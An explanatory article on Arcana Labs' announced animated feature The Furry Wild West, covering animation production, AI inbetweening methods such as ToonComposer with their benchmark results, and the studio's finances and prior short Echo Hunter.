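# The Furry Wild West: Arcana Labs' Animated Feature with AI-Generated Movement

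## How an animated film is made

*The Furry Wild West* is an animated family feature, a comic Western about a lion gunslinger and his dog sidekick. The AI production studio Arcana Labs announced it in August 2026 through TheWrap's article *AI Studio Arcana Labs to Produce Family Animated Feature*. Under the plan, people will write, design and storyboard the film, and AI will supply only the movement between their still images.

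How much of the film is left to AI depends on when movement is added and how much people have decided by then. Film runs at 24 frames a second, and *Zootopia 2* has 144,355 frames, according to *Filmmaking Process*, Disney Animation's guide to its own work. The guide puts the average time to make a Disney feature at three to five years. In Cartoon Brew's *After A $1.2 Billion Box Office Year (So Far)* (2026), an unnamed Pixar employee said the studio's future films would be limited to 16,500 person-weeks of labour, down from a range of 18,500 to more than 20,000. That limit is equivalent to over 300 people working for a year, but it covers the whole production, not just the movement.

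### From script to finished picture

A writer first writes a script, which sets out the scenes, dialogue and quite specific actions. Concept artists sketch the film's look, and designers decide how each character and background will appear. Story artists then draw the storyboard, a sequence of drawings that plans the film shot by shot (a shot is one unbroken view from one camera). Editors combine these drawings with rough dialogue and sound into a story reel, or animatic, which the director can watch from end to end. This is the time to drop a scene or change its pace. ScreenSkills' *Animation industry career map*, a guide from a British training body, points out that later changes take far more labour, and so more money.

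Actors usually record their lines before the animators begin, so that the animators can match the characters' mouths to the words and their gestures to the actors' delivery. Henne, Hickel and colleagues write in *The Making of Toy Story* that animators on the 1995 film, the first full-length computer-animated feature, could hear the soundtrack on headphones when they first opened a shot.

Computer animation needs two more steps before anything can move. Modellers build each character as a three-dimensional digital object. Riggers then give it a movable skeleton, called a rig, with controls that an animator works like the strings of a puppet. The rig determines what movements the character can make; ScreenSkills gives the example of how a big cat runs. Woody, the cowboy in *Toy Story*, had 712 controls, 212 of them in his face. A hand-drawn film has no rigs, so its animators have to redraw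 the character each time it moves.

Layout artists place the characters and the camera in each shot, choosing lenses, angles and camera moves. On *Toy Story* they also roughed out a character's path when it had to fit a moving camera. They often had trouble matching the pencil sketches, because a drawing can distort scale and perspective in ways that a three-dimensional set cannot.

In the next stage, animation, animators make the characters move and act. All later stages build on this movement. Foley's *How Hoppers went from hand-drawn storyboard to polished 3D animation* follows one scene of Pixar's 2026 film *Hoppers* from animation into simulation, where software adds detail such as fur and cloth, and then into lighting. Lighting artists place the light sources, and rendering software computes the finished image of each frame from the models, surfaces and lights. (In a traditional hand-drawn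 film, painters colour the drawings instead.) Compositors combine characters, backgrounds and effects into one picture. The editors, who have been replacing storyboard drawings in the reel with newer material all along, make the final cut with music and sound effects.

### What the animator decides

By the time a shot reaches an animator, other people have chosen the words, the look, the voice and the camera angle. The animator then creates the performance. Henne and colleagues describe animation as "acting by proxy".

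If the lion faces a rival and draws his pistol, the storyboard might show this in two panels, one with his paw beside the holster and one with the pistol levelled. The animator starts by choosing the key poses. In hand-drawn work, each is a key drawing, a still image that fixes an important pose or moment in the shot. The lion probably needs two more poses than the storyboard shows. In one, his shoulder drops and his paw pulls back before the draw, which animators call anticipation. In the other, his arm swings slightly too far before it settles.

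Animators also control timing, the number of frames an action takes. *Principles of Traditional Animation Applied to 3D Computer Animation* (Lasseter, 1987), a paper by a Pixar director trained in hand-drawn animation, repeats a demonstration from the Disney animators Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston. They took two drawings of a head, one leaning towards the right shoulder and one towards the left with the chin slightly raised, and varied only the number of drawings between them. With none, the character appears to have been hit by a tremendous force, with four he appears to be giving a crisp order, and with ten he appears to be stretching a sore muscle.

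Spacing is the distance a character moves from one frame to the next. If the lion's draw takes six frames, or a quarter of a second, his paw could move the same distance in each. Early animators worked much like that. Later animators found that they could put most of the drawings near the two poses and only one halfway between, so that the audience has time to see the poses and the character seems to zip between them. Viewers can follow a draw this fast only if they expect it. In an early computer-animated short that Lasseter describes, a bee leaves the screen in three or four frames, and the audience can follow because the bee spends much longer winding up.

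Timing and spacing also convey weight. Lasseter observes that two objects of identical size and shape can seem to have very different weights through timing alone. An animator could therefore use the same drawing for an iron revolver and a tin toy, but the lion would need longer to start and stop moving the revolver. His mane and tail should trail behind his body and come to rest after it.

A character's expression depends partly on which part of the body moves first. *Tricks to Animating Characters with a Computer* (Lasseter, 1994) advises moving the eyes a few frames before the head, and the head a few frames before the body, so that a thought seems to cause the action. A lion deciding whether to shoot would look at his rival well before his paw moves. If he were ambushed, his eyes would lead by only a couple of frames. If something hits him from behind, his body should move first and drag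 his head after it.

More movement is not always better. Laughing Place's *From Storyboards to Screen* reports on a panel about *Hoppers* at which the animator Cody Lyon recalled giving a teaser shot big gestures and having the director, Daniel Chong, reject it outright. The version that worked was small, deadpan and close to the storyboard. This gives some support to Arcana's division of labour, since the story artists had evidently done a good part of the acting already. But it took a director to see that lively, competent movement was wrong for the scene. Brian Green, a trainer at Pixar, says on the website of The Science Behind Pixar, an exhibition about the studio's methods, that an animator can produce a basic human walk in a day and that the hard part is giving it attitude.

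### Filling the gaps

Inbetweening means making the frames that lie between two key drawings or key poses. In hand-drawn animation, the animator sketches a timing chart beside a drawing, a line with marks that show where each inbetween should fall. Assistants then clean up the key drawings and draw the inbetweens. They follow the chart for timing, but still have to draw the character correctly in every new position.

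Animating a film is slow work. Henne and colleagues wrote in the 1990s that a single hand-drawn shot could occupy up to thirty people, as many as animated the whole of *Toy Story*. In *StructInbet*, a short paper on automating inbetweens, Pan and Xie (2025) write that traditional studios still depend heavily on manual labour to produce them. An extreme current case is *The Saga of Rex*, a hand-drawn feature that one artist began in 2012, with a friend helping on the inbetweens (Foley, 2026, *A single artist spent 14 years making this hand-drawn animated movie*).

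Computer animators have had automatic inbetweening for decades, without AI. In their software, a key pose is a set of numbers, one for each control of the rig at a given frame, and the software calculates the numbers in between by interpolation. *Einführung*, an introductory page in the manual for Blender, a widely used free program, gives a simple example. If a control has the value 0 at frame 0 and 10 at frame 25, the software calculates a value of 2 at frame 5.

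If that number were the height of the lion's paw, the paw would rise at a constant speed. An animator who wants a gentler start and finish bends the curve. One common S-shaped curve is 3t² − 2t³, where t is the fraction of the time that has passed. It gives about 1 instead of 2 at frame 5, and about 9 instead of 8 at frame 20. The two key poses stay the same, but the paw now starts slowly, speeds up in the middle and slows down again at the end.

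The computer's inbetweens can be wrong. In *Luxo Jr.*, Pixar's 1986 short about two desk lamps, the small lamp's base had to sit still, hop and land. Lasseter set three key values for its height: on the floor, at the top of the hop, and on the floor again. The software drew a smooth curve through all three, which dipped below zero at both ends and pushed the lamp through the floor. He fixed this by adding two key values that held the curve flat before and after the hop. In his first attempts at computer animation, he had posed the whole character, skipped ahead a few frames and posed it again, as he would have on paper, and found the computer's inbetweens "completely useless". He got usable ones by planning the action first and setting keys separately for different parts of the body.

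Professional practice is still much the same. In *Adaptive Interpolation-Synthesis for Motion In-Betweening on Keyframe-Based Animation* (2026), Raël, Boucher and Lhermitte of the French animation company Animaj describe animators who first set the main poses, get them approved, and then add more poses and adjust the curves by hand. The three call this second phase a major bottleneck.

A generative video model is an AI system trained on video that produces new moving images from text, stills or other video. It fills the gap between two poses differently from interpolation. An interpolated path follows from key values and a curve that the animator can see, so anyone who dislikes frame 14 can change the numbers behind it. A generative model has to produce the path itself, based on other footage, because two stills do not determine one. Between the paw at the holster and the levelled pistol,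 the lion could snap the gun up, raise it wearily or twirl it on a claw, and all three movements would match both stills.

Raël and colleagues found a version of this ambiguity in a model that predicts rig poses. When they trained it on randomly chosen poses, it could not infer when a sudden movement should happen, so it produced something like the average of all the possibilities, a smooth drift where the original moved abruptly. A generative model can avoid this averaging by producing one particular movement, but it may not be the one the director wanted. Pan and Xie asked six people to rate inbetweens on a five-point scale. ToonCrafter, a generative model for cartoons, scored 3.57 for character consistency but only 2.14 for matching the intended motion. Their own system, which also takes a skeleton showing the wanted pose, scored 3.86 for motion, although its image quality was rated lower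 (2.79 against 3.29). Six raters is very few, but the higher motion score makes sense because the skeleton supplied information about the intended movement that ToonCrafter lacked.

### Three ways to use AI

The Animaj model is a good example of AI as a tool within one stage. It works inside Maya, a standard animation program, and its output is a set of rig poses that animators can correct like any others. For each control at each frame, it calculates

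pose = (1 − β) × [(1 − α) × previous + α × next] + β × new

where "previous" and "next" are the animator's key poses and "new" is a pose the network makes from scratch. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1. The part in square brackets is ordinary interpolation with a learned timing, and it can never leave the range between the two key poses. An arm that swings past its target needs some of the "new" part. Two professional animators took 289 minutes to inbetween 70.2 seconds of animation by hand, and 83 minutes when they corrected the model's predictions instead.

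The company ran that test itself, and it was small. The model learned from 8.5 hours of handmade animation of a single character, and each character with its own rig needs its own model. A long-running series already has such material, but an original feature like Arcana's, about a new lion, does not.

AI can also replace a stage of production. As TheWrap describes the plan for *The Furry Wild West*, artists make what comes before the movement, and a model makes the movement. This would make the film a hybrid production, in which people make some stages or elements and generative AI makes others. In ordinary computer animation, the animator's moving characters still need lighting, surfaces and compositing. A video model that generates finished frames between two finished stills does all of that work for those frames, so generating the movement may include the work of several departments.

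The most extensive use of generative AI is the fully AI-generated film, in which every image comes from a generative model, even if people wrote, voiced or edited the film. TheWrap calls Arcana's earlier short *Echo Hunter*, which had a human cast, "AI-generated".

Productions mix these uses. *Kök Börü* is a 15-minute short that the AI video company Higgsfield showed in July 2026. A model made the first character designs, settings and layouts, which artists then refined by hand, according to AnimationXpress' *Higgsfield blends AI and artistry with animated short 'Kök Börü'* (2026). Actors performed the movement on camera, and software transferred it to the characters. Arcana plans nearly the reverse, with people drawing the designs and a model supplying the movement.

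## What Arcana Labs has announced, and what it made before

Nearly everything known about *The Furry Wild West* comes from one article by Roger Cheng, an exclusive published on 27 August 2026 by TheWrap, a Hollywood news site. Cheng reported that Arcana had optioned the film from Oren Lavie, an Israeli musician and children's author. An option gives the buyer the exclusive right, usually for a limited time, to make a film from a script, but does not oblige the buyer to make it. Erik Feig, whose credits include the *Step Up* dance films, is the producer. The story is a child-friendly take on the spaghetti Western, the Italian kind of Western that became popular in the 1960s. Arcana's chief executive, Jonathan Yunger, describes it as a film about "being seen for who you are".

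### The division of labour

In his own words, without quoting anyone at Arcana, Cheng describes how artists and AI divide the work. Besides the artists' writing, designs and storyboards, he mentions "executing on shots designed by humans ahead of time", but it is unclear whether the artists or the software execute the shots. Production List's *The Furry Wild West* (2026), an entry in a directory for film crews, lists "shot execution" among the artists' jobs. If that is right, the artists might also paint finished frames or correct the model's output. Lavie told TheWrap that Arcana's tools would work "alongside traditional animation techniques", which also suggests a larger human role, but he did not name the techniques.

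Assodigitale's *The Furry Wild West, il film d'animazione realizzato interamente con l'IA* (2026) describes the same hybrid production as TheWrap. But its headline, which means "the animated film made entirely with AI", could also lead readers to think that AI will do everything.

Cheng presents the project as a compromise at a tense time, with Netflix buying Ben Affleck's AI startup InterPositive and Amazon launching a GenAI Creators' Fund. He writes that the method preserves much of the human element, and he describes AI assistance in general as help with the more rote work. But animators create much of a character's performance, so animation is an odd place to look for rote work. Assodigitale similarly objects that Arcana would save money in a stage that directly affects how expressive the film is.

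Arcana told TheWrap that other studios were using similar techniques, with its tools, on various animation projects, but declined to name them. It had given a similar answer in Los Angeles Business Journal's *Arcana Labs Seeks a Balance for AI, Movies* (2025), saying that studios and streaming services were testing its platform and citing nondisclosure agreements. Such agreements are common in the film business, and the claim may well be true, but outsiders cannot examine those projects to judge how well the method works.

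### The money

An unnamed insider told TheWrap that the film would cost less than 10% of the typical $100 million budget for an animated film, or under $10 million. Cheng does not say whether this person works for Arcana. Assodigitale attributes the estimate to the company itself and gives it as a saving of up to 90%, which on a $100 million budget would mean a cost of at least $10 million. The difference probably comes from loose retelling, but it shows that the figure is only rough. There is a similar claim about *Critterz*, another animated feature made with AI.

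The size of the saving also depends on which studio is used for comparison. Assodigitale gives budgets of $85 million to $100 million for Illumination, the studio behind *Minions*, and $150 million to $250 million for Pixar. The insider's figure of $100 million is at the top of Illumination's range and well below Pixar's.

Who will pay for the film is unknown. In April 2025 Arcana Labs announced $5.5 million in funding, led by the investment firm SEMCAP AI (Arcana Labs, 2025). Arcana planned to spend the money on technology, marketing, a production arm and a training academy. Even the whole sum would cover just over half of a $10 million film.

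The film had no distributor when TheWrap announced it. A distributor gets a film into cinemas or onto streaming services, and may pay some of the budget in advance. Yunger said that an original script like Lavie's used to need approval from a major studio, and that "those gatekeepers are disappearing". A lower budget would make it easier to start without a studio. But Arcana still needs a company to release the film and pay for the advertising that a family film needs to reach parents.

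### What Arcana has not disclosed

On 31 August 2026, Production List listed the film as in development, with no start date and only Lavie under cast and crew. By early December there was apparently no further news of cast, crew, schedule, footage or financing. Arcana has not named a director or voice actors, and it has not given a budget or release date. It also has not said which model it will use, whether it will employ animators, or how much work people will do on the movement after the model generates it.

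The most important missing detail may be how many stills the artists make for each shot. A 90-minute film at 24 frames a second has 129,600 frames. With one still for every two seconds, artists would make 2,700 and the model would generate about 98% of the frames. The model's output would determine how the lion winds up before he draws, how fast he draws, and probably whether he looks frightened. With four stills a second, artists would make 21,600. The model would still generate five out of six frames, but the artists would have settled most of the acting, and the model's job would be close to ordinary inbetweening. Both versions fit the description "adding movement between stills", but the second requires eight times as many stills and animators who can pose a character in motion.

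### Lavie, Feig and Yunger

Lavie has already made one well-known film out of stills, the stop-motion video for his song "Her Morning Elegance". He co-directed it with Yuval and Merav Nathan, a married couple who work as animators in Tel Aviv. In stop motion, the crew photographs a scene, moves everything slightly, photographs it again, and then plays the photographs in sequence. The video shows a sleeping woman's dream, all of it set on her bed. Don't Take Pictures' *In Motion* describes how the camera stayed still while sheets and clothes moved across the mattress as birds, trains and fish.

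The Jerusalem Post's *In the frame for a Grammy* gives the number of photographs in the video as 2,321, while Don't Take Pictures gives 2,096. The team planned them with a storyboard. Eyal Landesman, the photographer, told The Jerusalem Post that he was used to capturing a single moment and now had to think about what came before and after each picture. The video was nominated for a Grammy for best short-form music video.

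The method announced for *The Furry Wild West* also involves stills and movement, but it only slightly resembles that of "Her Morning Elegance". In the earlier work, people made every still, and the movement consists only of the differences between one still and the next, so there were no gaps for software to fill. Lavie's experience of planning movement picture by picture should help him judge a model's output. He told TheWrap that Arcana's tools would help him bring the world to life "exactly the way I imagine it". To do that, he will need ways to correct the movement as well as the drawings.

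Feig has experience getting films financed and released. According to TheWrap's *Producer Erik Feig to Launch New Studio With $1 Billion Backing*, he was co-president of the studio Lionsgate, founded or ran several other production businesses, and worked on films including *The Hurt Locker* and *La La Land*. His new studio has Saudi backing. Anime News Network reports that it is now called The Arena and is developing an animated series based on the video game *Fatal Fury*. TheWrap's announcement of *The Furry Wild West* names Feig personally as producer and does not mention The Arena, so there is no reason to assume that the studio's $1 billion is funding the film.

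Yunger comes from live-action films. He joined Millennium Media, an independent production and sales company, in 2011, and Screen Daily reported his promotion from co-president to president. He worked there on action series such as *The Expendables* and the *Has Fallen* films. Worth's *Jonathan Yunger*, a promotional profile, credits him with work on more than fifty films. This experience is useful for selling a film without a major studio, but none of the films in these profiles is animated. Arcana Labs' advisers include an art director and a creature designer from *Avatar*. The company lists no animator among its executives or advisers, though its team of more than forty people may include some.

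### Arcana's software

Yunger founded Arcana with Hank Hoffman, a writer and producer. He told Los Angeles Business Journal that the two had become obsessed with the image generator Midjourney, then frustrated because getting the right picture meant hours of repeated "rolling". They also disliked paying for several AI services and moving files between them. So they created Arcana AI, a website where subscribers can use many image and video tools in one place. The company said in April 2025 that the site had more than 100,000 users and that the company had over twenty films in development. The newspaper credits Arcana with the AI video of Gaza as a beach resort that Donald Trump reposted.

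Reports disagree about whether Arcana AI is the company's own model. TechRadar's *This movie is fully AI-generated and has a fully SAG-AFTRA cast* states that Arcana developed the model behind *Echo Hunter*, its 2025 science-fiction short, and that the model shares the company's name. Derho (2025), in *Is SAG-AFTRA Approved 'Echo Hunter' the Future of Filmmaking or a Glitch?*, calls the model a "proprietary engine".

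Arcana Labs' *Arcana FAQ* advertises access to the industry's leading models under a single subscription. In its 2025 press release, Arcana Labs called the platform "model-agnostic". For still images, customers could choose between Arcana's "signature models" and outside ones such as DALL·E, Flux and Stable Diffusion. For video, they could train custom models, but the only motion models the company named came from other companies, including Kling, Runway, Minimax and Luma.

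Arcana AI is best described as a service for using other companies' models, along with some of Arcana's own. Arcana has not said whether it built its own models from scratch or adapted existing ones. Arcana Labs advertises *Echo Hunter* as "generated entirely with Arcana AI", which could be true even if models from Runway or Minimax made every moving image, provided the team used them through Arcana's website.

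The motion models matter most for *The Furry Wild West*. If Arcana still depends on outside suppliers for them, rival studios can buy much the same movement, and Arcana's advantage would have to come from its artists, its interface or its custom training. Arcana could also switch to a better model halfway through production, but would then have to keep the lion's movement consistent. The evidence about suppliers is from 2025, and Arcana may have trained a video model since.

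### Echo Hunter

*Echo Hunter* is the best available evidence of what Arcana can do. The 22-minute film follows a hunter of clones who begins to doubt himself when memories of a forgotten life return. Its writer and director, Kavan Cardoza, also known as Kavan the Kid, had already drawn millions of viewers to unauthorised AI shorts about *Star Wars* and Batman. Arcana made the film with Phantom X, an AI studio that Cardoza co-founded. According to Woolf Lapin's industry blog post, also titled *Echo Hunter*, Cardoza led a team of three, and the two companies launched the film in May 2025 at AI on the Lot, an event about AI in film.

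Arcana sells a course on how Cardoza worked. His outline in *How to make Echo Hunter?* begins with still images, which an image model such as Flux generates from written prompts. To keep a character's face the same from shot to shot, the filmmaker trains a LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), a small add-on to the model, on selected pictures of that character. One layer of a model might be a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million in all. A LoRA of rank 16 leaves those numbers unchanged and trains two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product is added to the original grid. The two grids hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as the original. Inpainting, which regenerates one marked area of a picture, can then put the character into a scene.

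Next, a video model turns the stills into moving shots. For acting, the course teaches Runway Act 2, which transfers a filmed performance to a generated character. The filmmaker then edits the shots and adds sound. The course shows that outside models were a normal part of Cardoza's work, but he built it around methods from the time of the film's release, so it is not an exact record of which tool made which shot.

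The cast were members of SAG-AFTRA, the American union for screen actors and broadcasters. Breckin Meyer, who appeared in *Clueless*, plays the lead, with Danielle Bisutti, Taylor John Smith and others. Derho reports that the filmmakers captured the actors' likenesses, voices and movements, and Woolf Lapin adds that Phantom X made custom models of them. TechRadar focuses more on the voices, which the filmmakers attached to AI-generated versions of the actors. All the footage came from AI models. It is not clear how much of the movement on screen originated with the actors and how much with a video model.

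The union's approval mattered because actors had gone on strike in 2023, partly to stop studios from copying them with AI without consent. Derho calls *Echo Hunter* the first fully AI-generated film with a SAG-AFTRA cast and stresses that the actors agreed and were paid. Los Angeles Business Journal confirms that Arcana had a contract with the union. Yunger told the paper that Arcana sought it to show that "we can all work together". Neither the contract's terms nor any union statement about the film appears to be public. Meyer and Smith also sit on Arcana's advisory board, so they are not independent supporters of the company.

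The reviews were friendly but came mostly from people who already liked AI films. Derho, who describes himself as an "AI Guy and aspiring filmmaker", found the film moving. Woolf Lapin called it really good and counted several hundred thousand views in a month. TechRadar was less enthusiastic. It found the story and visual style coherent, but it also found flaws and a plot that borrowed obviously from *Blade Runner* and *The Matrix*, and it noted that people had to do plenty of fine-tuning. Both TechRadar and Derho worried about the film workers the union contract did not cover, such as cinematographers and costume designers.

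### How the two films differ

Arcana is not simply repeating *Echo Hunter* with animals. It has moved people to different parts of the work.

| Work | *Echo Hunter* | *The Furry Wild West*, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Cardoza | Lavie |
| Look of characters and settings | AI models, using prompts and the actors' likenesses | Artists |
| Stills for each shot | AI models, with retouching | Artists |
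| Movement | Actors' performances and AI models | AI, between the artists' stills |
| Voices | Union actors | Not announced |

The two films may use much the same technique to make stills move, but the stills come from different sources. Artists will design the lion and his town in *The Furry Wild West*, whereas models generated the look of *Echo Hunter*, so *The Furry Wild West* is arguably the more human film.

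People may contribute less to the movement in *The Furry Wild West* than they did in *Echo Hunter*, where Meyer and the other actors supplied at least some of the gestures and expressions. In the announced plan for the new film, nobody acts out the lion's movements, and the only human guidance that TheWrap mentions is the stills and the planning of the shots. Arcana could add more by filming actors and transferring their movement to the animals, as Higgsfield did for *Kök Börü*, or by hiring animators to draw extra poses and fix mistakes. Either would cost money, and Arcana hasn't announced plans to do either.

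*Echo Hunter* is therefore weak evidence that Arcana can make the new film. It shows that Arcana and its partners can finish a coherent short with realistic human characters, whose acting came partly from real people. A 90-minute cartoon would be about four times as long, and its lion would need a style of movement that no actor had supplied. The union's approval also doesn't cover the jobs most at risk, because SAG-AFTRA represents the actors who might voice the lion, while Hollywood's animators have their own union.

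## ToonComposer: how a model fills in movement between drawings

Arcana has not published its method, but TheWrap's description of it, "adding movement between stills", fits a technique called generative inbetweening, in which a video model receives a few images from a shot and generates the frames between them. *ToonComposer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail one such system for cartoons, from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Arcana may use something different, but any system that works from stills has to solve much the same problems.

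### Why blending two drawings fails

The simplest way to make a frame between two drawings is to average their colours, pixel by pixel. If one drawing shows the lion's paw beside his holster and the next shows the pistol levelled, the average has two half-transparent arms, one lowered and one raised, and no arm in the middle. On screen, the first drawing would fade into the second without any movement.

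Video interpolation software improves on this by estimating optical flow, a map of where each part of one image has gone in the next. It can then slide the arm's pixels halfway. This works well when the two images are nearly alike. But a rising arm uncovers fur that the earlier drawing does not show, and a turning head brings a new side of the face into view, so rearranging the existing pixels is not enough. Cartoons are harder still because, according to Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *SketchKeyAnime*, their large areas of flat colour give the software little to match, and their sharp outlines break or double when it matches them wrongly.

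*Destination-Conditioned Adaptation with Semantic-Geometric Alignment for Generative Inbetweening* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own generative system with FILM, an older interpolation program. On one set of test videos, FILM's individual frames were slightly closer to the originals, but its clips were much less like real video. FILM scored 0.229 on LPIPS, which measures how different each frame looks from the real one, and the generative system scored 0.241. On FVD, which compares whole clips with real video and so takes movement into account, FILM scored 568 and the generative system 292. Lower is better on both measures.

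### From noise to video

A generative video model learns what movement looks like from examples. Software first compresses each training clip into a smaller array of numbers, called a latent, which a decoder can turn back into pictures. The computer then mixes random noise into the latent, and the model learns to predict how to get from the noise to the clip. ToonComposer's training objective, in slightly simplified notation, is

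L = E ‖ (z₀ − η) − f(zₜ, c, t) ‖²

Here z₀ is the latent of a real cartoon clip, and η is an array of random noise of the same size. Their mixture is zₜ = (1 − t)z₀ + tη, where t, between 0 and 1, is the proportion of noise. The conditions c are the coloured frame, the sketches and a text description. The model f estimates z₀ − η, the direction from the noise to the clip. The double bars and the small 2 stand for the sum of the squared errors in the individual numbers. E is the average over many clips, noise samples and values of t, and L is the resulting loss, which training makes as small as it can.

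For example, if one number in the latent has a true value of 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and t is 0.25, the mixture is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5. The correct direction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. If the model outputs 1.0, its squared error is 0.04. The correct output recovers the original value, because 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.8.

To make a new shot, the computer starts from pure noise, where t is 1, and runs the model to get a direction. It moves the numbers a short way in that direction and runs the model again. Xu and colleagues use 50 steps. One big step would produce a blur, because pure noise is compatible with every clip that fits the drawings, and the estimate with the smallest expected error is the average of all those clips. After a few short steps, the mixture contains faint traces of one arm position rather than another, and later estimates build on those traces. This lets a generative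 model avoid the averaged drift that Raël and colleagues saw in their pose predictor. Each new sample of noise can also produce a different performance from the same two drawings.

### How the drawings steer the model

ToonComposer builds on Wan 2.1, a general video model that can generate a video from a first frame and a text description. The result may look convincing but not end the way the director wants. If the shot should end with the pistol levelled, the model must be given that pose and its timing.

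The system needs at least one coloured frame, one line sketch and a text prompt. It adds the latent of the coloured frame to the noisy latent at the matching point in time, and uses zeros where there is no coloured frame. It turns the sketch into tokens, small blocks of numbers, and gives them the same position code as their video frame. An operation called attention then compares all the tokens with each other, so a sketch for frame 33 directly affects that frame and indirectly affects the frames around it.

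Artists can add more sketches at any point in the shot and set how strictly the output should follow them. They can also mark part of a sketch as undrawn. In one example, the model treated an unmarked blank area as part of the drawing and produced a flat blue train. When the artist marked the area, the model filled in a detailed, moving train.

Because the sketches need no colour, ToonComposer does the colouring and inbetweening together. If Arcana's system works like this, the "stills" could be one finished painting and a few line drawings per shot, which would take far less work than painting every still.

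Other systems use different methods to make the video match the stills. *Transforming Image Editors into Video Editors* (2026) describes a method that keeps the latents of the key frames fixed while removing noise from the frames between them. Xu and colleagues feed in the last frame with a weight that rises from 0 at the start of the shot to 1 at the end, so the early frames stay close to the opening and the later ones move toward the final pose.

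A model trained on live-action footage also has to learn how cartoons look. ToonCrafter, which *Neural Controlled Directional Frame Generation for Sprite Animation* (2026) calls a landmark, adapted a video model to cartoons in 2024 by retraining the layers that handle appearance but not those that handle movement. Newer models like Wan handle both in the same layers, so Li, Wang and colleagues added a small adapter, similar to the LoRA in Cardoza's course, that compares each part of a frame only with other parts of that frame. The adapter can change how a frame looks without disturbing what Wan has learned about movement.

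Wan learned how things move mainly from footage of real people, animals and objects. For *The Furry Wild West*, that should help with a walking horse or a swinging saloon door, but it could be a weakness when a gunslinger has to wind up like a Disney character before drawing a gun, because real people don't move that way.

### What ToonComposer's tests found

Li, Wang and colleagues trained ToonComposer on 37,000 cartoon clips from internal sources. They used software to make sketches from the clips in several drawing styles, so that the model would not depend on one artist's line. They tested the model on clips from cartoon films, again using sketches made by software, and compared its output with the real frames. They also created PKBench, a set of 30 original scenes, each with a coloured frame, a text description and two sketches by professional artists, one for the start and one for the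 end. PKBench has no finished animation to compare with, so software rated the output on qualities such as smoothness.

The other systems were ToonCrafter, LVCD and AniDoc. In a separate study, 47 people watched the results for 30 scenes and picked the best-looking video and the one with the best movement.

| System | LPIPS on film clips (lower is better) | Smoothness on PKBench | Aesthetic score on PKBench | Votes for looks | Votes for movement |
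|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToonComposer | 0.179 | 0.991 | 0.735 | 71.0% | 68.6% |
| ToonCrafter | 0.383 | 0.967 | 0.682 | 17.0% | 18.2% |
| LVCD | 0.391 | 0.972 | 0.648 | 7.5% | 7.9% |
| AniDoc | 0.373 | 0.984 | 0.661 | 4.5% | 5.3% |

ToonComposer beat ToonCrafter, LVCD and AniDoc on every measure, and by a wide margin with viewers. But the three comparisons weren't independent. LVCD and AniDoc only colour line drawings and need a sketch for every frame, so the researchers used ToonCrafter to make the missing sketches. Any mistake in those sketches counted against all three competitors. The results are good evidence that ToonComposer beats a process built around ToonCrafter. They don't show that its output is good enough for a cinema, because viewers only chose the best of the four.

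*TimeColor* (2026), a paper on a rival colouring system, includes a test of ToonComposer. Four evenly spaced sketches gave results closer to the original frames than a first and last sketch alone, but closely spaced sketches made the output noisy. An artist who dislikes the movement therefore can't count on improving it by adding more drawings with this model.

SketchKeyAnime, a newer system by Li, Zhang and colleagues, works from one coloured image and a few sketches. With two, three or five sketches per clip, it followed the drawings more closely than ToonCrafter and had a better average FVD (383 against 423), though ToonCrafter's individual frames scored better on another measure of image quality. Eleven viewers chose SketchKeyAnime for overall quality 52% of the time and ToonCrafter 23%. The researchers did not compare it with ToonComposer, and they used clips of only 15 frames at 256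 by 256 pixels, about a thirtieth of the pixels in a high-definition frame, so the system is a long way from producing a feature.

### What the scores miss about acting

The smoothness scores in the table rank the three losing systems in the opposite order from the viewers' votes. AniDoc's movement was the smoothest of the three and got the fewest votes, while ToonCrafter's was the least smooth and got the most. Three systems are too few to prove a rule, and the viewers also saw some of the film clips. Still, a plausible explanation is that viewers may prefer a lion who winds up, snaps the pistol out and stops dead to one whose paw floats evenly from holster to firing position, even though the second moves more smoothly.

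LPIPS has a different limitation because it compares each frame with one existing version of the scene. If the lion drew its gun quickly in that version, a weary draw would score badly even if it was funnier.

Tencent's HY team (2026), in *AniMatrix*, had the same difficulty with a model for Japanese-style animation. Clips with strong, expressive movement often got worse FVD scores than static and physically plausible ones. The team left FVD out of its main evaluation and had 15 professionals with at least three years' experience in animation or motion graphics rate the clips. They gave AniMatrix 3.81 out of 5 for artistic movement, against 3.26 for Seedance-Pro 1.0 and 3.05 for Wan 2.2, both general video models. Tencent was testing its own model, and each clip started from a single image, so the model wasn't filling in movement between two. Still, the judges were well qualified, and their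 scores suggest that training for animation helps.

*AnimationBench* (2026) tries to automate some of this judgement. An AI system that can interpret video answers questions such as whether a character crouches before jumping. Of the models tested, Seedance 2.0 scored highest for anticipation, with 72 out of 100. No model scored above 64 for follow-through, the way hair or clothing keeps moving after the body stops, which matters for a hero with a mane and a tail. The benchmark leaves out timing because the right timing depends on the style and the story. That is sensible, but timing is a large part of what a director would want to judge.

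### How many drawings, and where

If people draw one still for every second of a 90-minute film, they supply 5,400 of its 129,600 frames and the model supplies 124,200, or about 96%. Other spacings give these totals:

| One still every | Stills from people | Frames from the model | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1,080 | 128,520 | 99% |
| 1 second | 5,400 | 124,200 | 96% |
| 10 frames | 12,960 | 116,640 | 90% |
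| 5 frames | 25,920 | 103,680 | 80% |

With one still every five seconds, the lion could pull out his pistol, fire it and put it away between two stills. With one per second, the stills might show him before and after he pulls it out, but if that took only six frames, they could miss the whole movement.

The last two rows are close to ordinary practice in computer animation, where the main poses are 5 to 10 frames apart on average, according to Raël and colleagues. Going from one still per second to one every ten frames lowers the model's share of frames only from 96% to 90%, but it requires 2.4 times as many drawings and gives people far more control over the performance.

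The position of the drawings matters too. Li, Wang and colleagues demonstrate a shot of 69 frames, or just under three seconds. In a shot that long, five evenly spaced drawings would fall on frames 1, 18, 35, 52 and 69, so none would show the lion's draw if it happened between frames 40 and 46. An artist could instead put the five drawings on frames 1, 36, 40, 46 and 52, to show him standing, winding up, starting the draw, overshooting and settling.

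Li, Zhang and colleagues prepared their model for sketches clustered in fast passages by including such examples in its training. ToonComposer might handle these clusters less well because it has trouble with dense sketches.

### Common failures and what can fix them

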